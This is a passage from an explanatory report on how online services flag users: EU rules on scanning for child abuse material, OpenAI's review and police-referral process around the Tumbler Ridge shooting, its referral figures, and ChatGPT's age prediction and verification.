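### European figures and temporary scanning rules

European police forces have published figures on how many reports turn out to be relevant. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, received 205,728 reports from the American centre in 2024 and considered 106,353 of them (52%) relevant under German criminal law.

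The software may still have flagged the other half correctly, because a picture can break a company's rules, or American law, without being a crime in Germany. The figure also combines reports from many companies and all their detection methods, so it can't show how accurate any one classifier is. Even when a report counts as relevant, the police may be unable to identify anyone from it.

Older figures from Ireland separate some of these outcomes. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, obtained data on 4,192 referrals that the Irish police received from the centre in 2020. The police confirmed 852, or 20%, as child abuse material and classed 471, or 11%, as false positives. Most referrals were in neither group. Counting every referral not confirmed as abuse material as a mistake would give an error rate of 80%, about seven times the share the police classed as false positives.

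For the people in those 471 referrals, a false positive is considerably worse than a useless tip that wastes an officer's time, because it can put an innocent person's name and family photos in a police file.

In the EU, companies need a legal basis to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material, because the ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. A temporary regulation adopted in 2021 created an exception for services that scan voluntarily, but it requires human oversight. If software finds a picture that nobody has previously identified as abuse, or a conversation that looks like grooming, a person must confirm the suspicion before the service reports it. Services must also publish yearly figures on their errors.

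Mark's case would have met that requirement, since a reviewer confirmed the flag. The rule keeps a classifier from reporting someone on its own, but it doesn't specify how much of the context the reviewer has to see.

The regulation was meant to apply only until the EU agreed on a permanent law. Lawmakers couldn't agree in time, so in 2024 they extended it to 3 April 2026. Voluntary scanning of private messages after that date depends on a further extension or another legal basis.

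## Case reports: chatbot monitoring, police referrals and age prediction

A chatbot company deciding whether to tell the police about a user's violent messages has to judge what that person might do next, whereas a service that reports a child-abuse picture is reporting something that already exists. In June 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned a user over violent messages without telling the police, and eight months later she killed eight people in Canada.

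### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for users who may be planning violence. Software scans what people write and how they behave, using classifiers, hash matching, blocklists and "reasoning models" (language models that work through a problem before they answer). Trained staff then assess each flagged account or conversation, along with the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. Jonas's reviewer had considerably less information than this.

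The staff can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review or decide that the user broke the rules. If they ban someone, OpenAI may also close that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, which requires tracing as well as monitoring. Users can appeal. OpenAI says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", which is poor wording because an appeal should also be able to reverse the outcome. It doesn't say whether a different person decides the appeal.

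Staff investigate a few cases in more depth, rating the risk against structured criteria, and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". People therefore review a case before it is referred, probably at more than one stage.

All of this is the company's own description. It omits the number of reviewers, how long they spend on a case and how often they reject a flag.

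### Tumbler Ridge, from the ban to the lawsuit

OpenAI's software flagged the future shooter's account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it for rule violations and a possible police referral. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", according to a letter from the company's vice president of global policy to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026).

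The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that about a dozen employees had discussed whether to alert the Canadian police after the user described gun violence over several days. According to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a summary of the report by the technology news site The Decoder, management decided against contacting the police. Fortune (2026) summarises the same report as if the employees had made the decision themselves.

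The user soon opened a second account, whose existence OpenAI has confirmed. According to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026), she continued to discuss violence there until the attack. The magazine says it reviewed material from her chats, but The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the article doesn't disclose its sources.

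On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and brother at home and six people at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia, then killed herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the shooting. It discovered the second account only after her name became public.

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a weapon or a date. Under the new criteria, it would now refer the account it had banned in June. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In March, British Columbia's chief coroner announced an inquest that will consider the role of AI, according to Castanet's *Should OpenAI apologize to Tumbler Ridge residents* (2026). In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam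 Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in California on 21 September 2026. They allege that OpenAI's safety staff recommended telling the police and that its leaders declined. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) attributes some of this to the *Wall Street Journal* and whistleblowers. The province wants compensation for its costs, including a new school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

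No court has tested these allegations. The complaint relies on a 1976 California ruling about a psychotherapist's duty when a patient threatens someone, according to a practitioner's reading in *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). No court has applied that duty to an AI company. OpenAI denies the claims in similar lawsuits by victims and their families, and by late September it had not answered the substance of any of the Tumbler Ridge cases.

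The province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province intends to amend its complaint once it has the logs, so the allegations may still change.

### A threshold, missing information and a second account

The software found the first account and people reviewed it. The threatened journalist did not get as much from Meta until she used her contacts. Because people had reviewed the account, Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, called the outcome "fundamentally a human error", according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. That is misleading if it suggests that a reviewer was careless. O'Leary says the same account would lead to a referral under the new criteria, so the old criteria may have been the problem.

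Her claim is hard to test because anyone who reviews the account now already knows what happened. OpenAI could mix such conversations with similar ones from users who never hurt anyone, and ask reviewers who don't know the outcomes which ones they would refer. It would have to change enough details in the Tumbler Ridge messages that the reviewers wouldn't recognise them.

The word "imminent" in the threshold is a problem because someone can be dangerous long before choosing a date for an attack. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that the FBI has arrested a person for allegedly giving the shooter advice and money during the six months before the attack. The accused has pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is true, much of the planning came after the June ban, and OpenAI may have been right that no attack was imminent. But the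 magazine also reports that the shooter had named a real shopping mall as a target on the first account, though she then insisted the scenario wasn't real.

OpenAI's reviewers also saw only part of her life. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that the police had dealt with her over her mental health. The game platform Roblox banned an account she had used in a simulated shooting spree, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The alleged planning with the accused took place in private messages on Discord.

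A reviewer who is unsure still has good reason to refer some cases, because the police may have information the reviewer lacks. They could also learn that there is an innocent explanation, such as that the user writes crime novels. But a police file can mislead too, because a history of mental illness may make a harmless person look more dangerous.

The clearest technical failure was that OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return didn't find her second account for eight months. In Jonas's case, the software made the opposite error and treated two people as one. If OpenAI accepts weaker evidence for linking accounts, it will find more returning users but also ban more people who merely share a device with a banned user. O'Leary's letter doesn't say whether the software ever flagged the second account. If it did, a reviewer who couldn't see the earlier ban would have had to judge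 the new messages without that history.

OpenAI hasn't said exactly when it changed its referral criteria, according to Global News. O'Leary wrote only that the company had brought in experts to refine them "several months ago". If the new criteria were in force before the shooting, OpenAI could have rechecked old bans against them, and it says it would have referred this one to police. A service that lowers its referral threshold should recheck the most serious cases that fell just short of the old one.

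### Who decides when to call the police

Canadian privacy law allows companies to give personal information to the authorities if they believe there is a risk of significant harm, but doesn't require them to, according to Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. OpenAI therefore set its own threshold for doing so, which Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called a "black box". At the end of April, the Canadian AI Safety Institute was still negotiating which of the company's safety protocols it would see.

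In November 2026, OpenAI's Brian Fishman gave evidence to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls at a dance class in 2024. He said experts on the legal team make the judgement calls, according to *Southport Inquiry*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics. Knowing what the company is allowed to disclose doesn't qualify lawyers to judge whether a teenager is dangerous, so it matters how much weight they give to the behavioural experts.

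If the lawsuit is right, the employees who had studied the messages wanted to tell the police and their superiors overruled them. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, those employees had epistemic access but no causal power. If *Fortune*'s version is right, they had both and decided against a referral. OpenAI could make such disputes easier to resolve by recording each recommendation and requiring managers to explain any rejection in writing. A regulator could then check a sample of the rejected recommendations before serious harm occurred.

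### The case for more referrals and the risk to innocent users

People who want more referrals can point out that a mass shooting is irreversible, while most mistaken police inquiries are not. The police can also do things a chatbot company can't, such as speak to the family or find out whether someone has access to guns. A ban does none of this, and in Tumbler Ridge it didn't keep the user off ChatGPT.

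*Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national standard. With a common standard, a user's chance of a police visit would at least not depend on which chatbot they chose. It would also let elected politicians, rather than companies, decide how much risk justifies a report.

OpenAI has defended its caution about referring users to the police, saying that unannounced visits can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects stricter rules to catch more innocent users, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). He compares these users to parents reported over bathtub photos and to people who struggled to get their names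 off no-fly lists. He says any such system needs a threshold for deciding who is role-playing, who is fantasising and who might be serious.

False positives are a strong objection to monitoring chats for potential attackers, because real attackers are so rare that most flags will probably be wrong. Human reviewers can remove many of these false positives, but they can't reliably judge someone's intentions from a chat. Some of the people flagged may also be asking for help with thoughts that frighten them. If they expect the chatbot to report them, they may stop telling anyone.

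A YouTube executive told the Southport Inquiry that reporting every piece of hate speech the company removes would be impractical because of the volume, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. The executive is probably right about hate speech in general, much of which threatens nobody in particular, but the argument is much weaker for messages in which someone describes attacking a real place.

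A legal duty to report could also lead to more doubtful tips, as the REPORT Act may have done for child abuse. A law could reduce this by requiring a short explanation of the evidence and protecting companies that reasonably decide not to report.

Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that Solomon has asked OpenAI to reassess every message it flagged in the past year. The results could show how many more people the new criteria would refer to the police, which anyone weighing the two sides needs to know. The harm from a mistaken referral also depends on how the police respond. A phone call from an officer with mental health training does far less harm to an innocent user than an armed team at the door.

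### More than 200 referrals in three months

In a post on 30 October 2026, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the post gives no breakdown by place or outcome, no figure for an earlier quarter and no way to check the number.

Two hundred referrals in a quarter is a little over two a day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI refers at most about one in a million each quarter. A small team could spend hours on each referral. If reviewers are short of time, it is more likely to be at an earlier stage, when they decide which flags deserve a closer look.

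The number doesn't show whether OpenAI refers too many people or too few. For that, one would need at least these figures:

| Missing figure | What it would help to show | Why it is hard to interpret or obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Flags for violence that staff reviewed | How many cases reviewers filter out and how much time they have | One user can trigger many flags |
| Referrals that the police found baseless | How many harmless users OpenAI reported | The police may not tell OpenAI what they found |
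| Serious harms by users OpenAI didn't refer | How often the software or the staff missed a danger | Many become known only after an attack, if at all |

Even with feedback from the police, some referrals would be hard to classify. If an officer visits a teenager who then abandons a plan, there may be no crime to record, so a referral that worked could look baseless. The police would need a category for cases where the concern was reasonable but nobody committed a crime. OpenAI links to two news reports in its post as examples of referrals that made a difference, but doesn't say how often that happens.

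Missed harms are even harder to assess. Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* reports that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism lists more than 30 publicly known cases in which it says people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, and links them to over 70 deaths. Some of these may not be missed referrals, because the users may have asked only questions that nobody would have had reason to flag. The cases involve eleven AI models, but OpenAI could review those involving ChatGPT and publish whether its software flagged each user and what the reviewers decided.

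For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data, 146 requests for the content of chats and other material, and 126,597 reports to the American child-protection clearing house. It doesn't count the referrals OpenAI makes to the police on its own initiative, so it can't show whether these increased after the criteria changed. The company has promised a safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027, with data and anonymised examples from the second half of 2026, as TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* also reports.

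In the same post, OpenAI announces measures that don't involve the police. If a conversation suggests that someone is fixated on violence, ChatGPT will be able to end it automatically, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Automation is easier to defend for these measures than for police referrals, because wrongly ending a chat is much less serious than wrongly referring someone. But someone writing a thriller could have chats ended every day, and OpenAI has given no figures for how often the software will make mistakes.

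### Guessing a user's age

OpenAI also monitors behaviour to estimate users' ages, using a system it began introducing in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and what age they gave. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the person discusses. If the model's estimate indicates that someone may be under 18, ChatGPT can apply teenage settings even if they entered an adult's date of birth.

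These settings reduce content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. OpenAI is also working on stricter limits on information about weapons for users it predicts are teenagers, even when nothing in their chats suggests violent intent. When the system can't determine a user's age confidently, it applies the teenage settings. This default is reasonable because seeing harmful material may hurt a child more than temporarily losing access to it hurts an adult. But it also means more adults will have to prove their age.

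Suppose Marta, the history teacher, uses ChatGPT on weekday afternoons to write exercises for her pupils. Her topics and hours could resemble those of a pupil doing homework. The age prediction can change over time, so the service might switch her to the teenage version after months in the adult one. It would email her to ask her to verify her age, and her account would keep working in the meantime.

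To correct the mistake, Marta can take a live selfie, upload a government identity document or, in some countries, do both. Persona, an outside company, checks the selfie or document. OpenAI says Persona deletes it within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once she verifies her age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on her account.

Marta has to hand over more personal data because the software misread the data it already had. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes this as the main complaint of adults placed in the teenage version. She can object by email to the use of her data, but the verification process includes no question about why her chats might resemble a pupil's. Biometric Update describes it as an appeals process based on selfie biometrics, and OpenAI's help page doesn't mention a human reviewer.

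For age, that may be better than a sympathetic reviewer, because a document such as a passport can prove that Marta is 18 but not that a user doesn't intend to hurt anyone. The process also ends the profiling, so some people may be willing to submit a selfie. It works less well for an adult who looks young and has no accepted identity document, or for someone who refuses on principle to give biometric data to another company. They can keep using ChatGPT, but OpenAI will treat them as teenagers.

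At launch, OpenAI said that misclassified users would "always" have a quick way to restore full access. Its help page now says that the availability of verification varies by account, although adults can verify their age at any time if an updated prediction has moved them to the teenage version.

Outside experts can't yet tell how well the system works. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, support a separate experience for minors but want evidence that its protections work. The October post gives no figure for how many adults OpenAI has wrongly treated as teenagers.

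As with appeals, counting corrections wouldn't produce a reliable error rate. Teenagers whom the software mistakes for adults, for example, have little reason to complain. OpenAI can't test the model on people who have already proved their age, because it has promised to stop predicting their ages. It would need adults and teenagers who agree to verify their age for a test, and they might use ChatGPT somewhat differently from everyone else.
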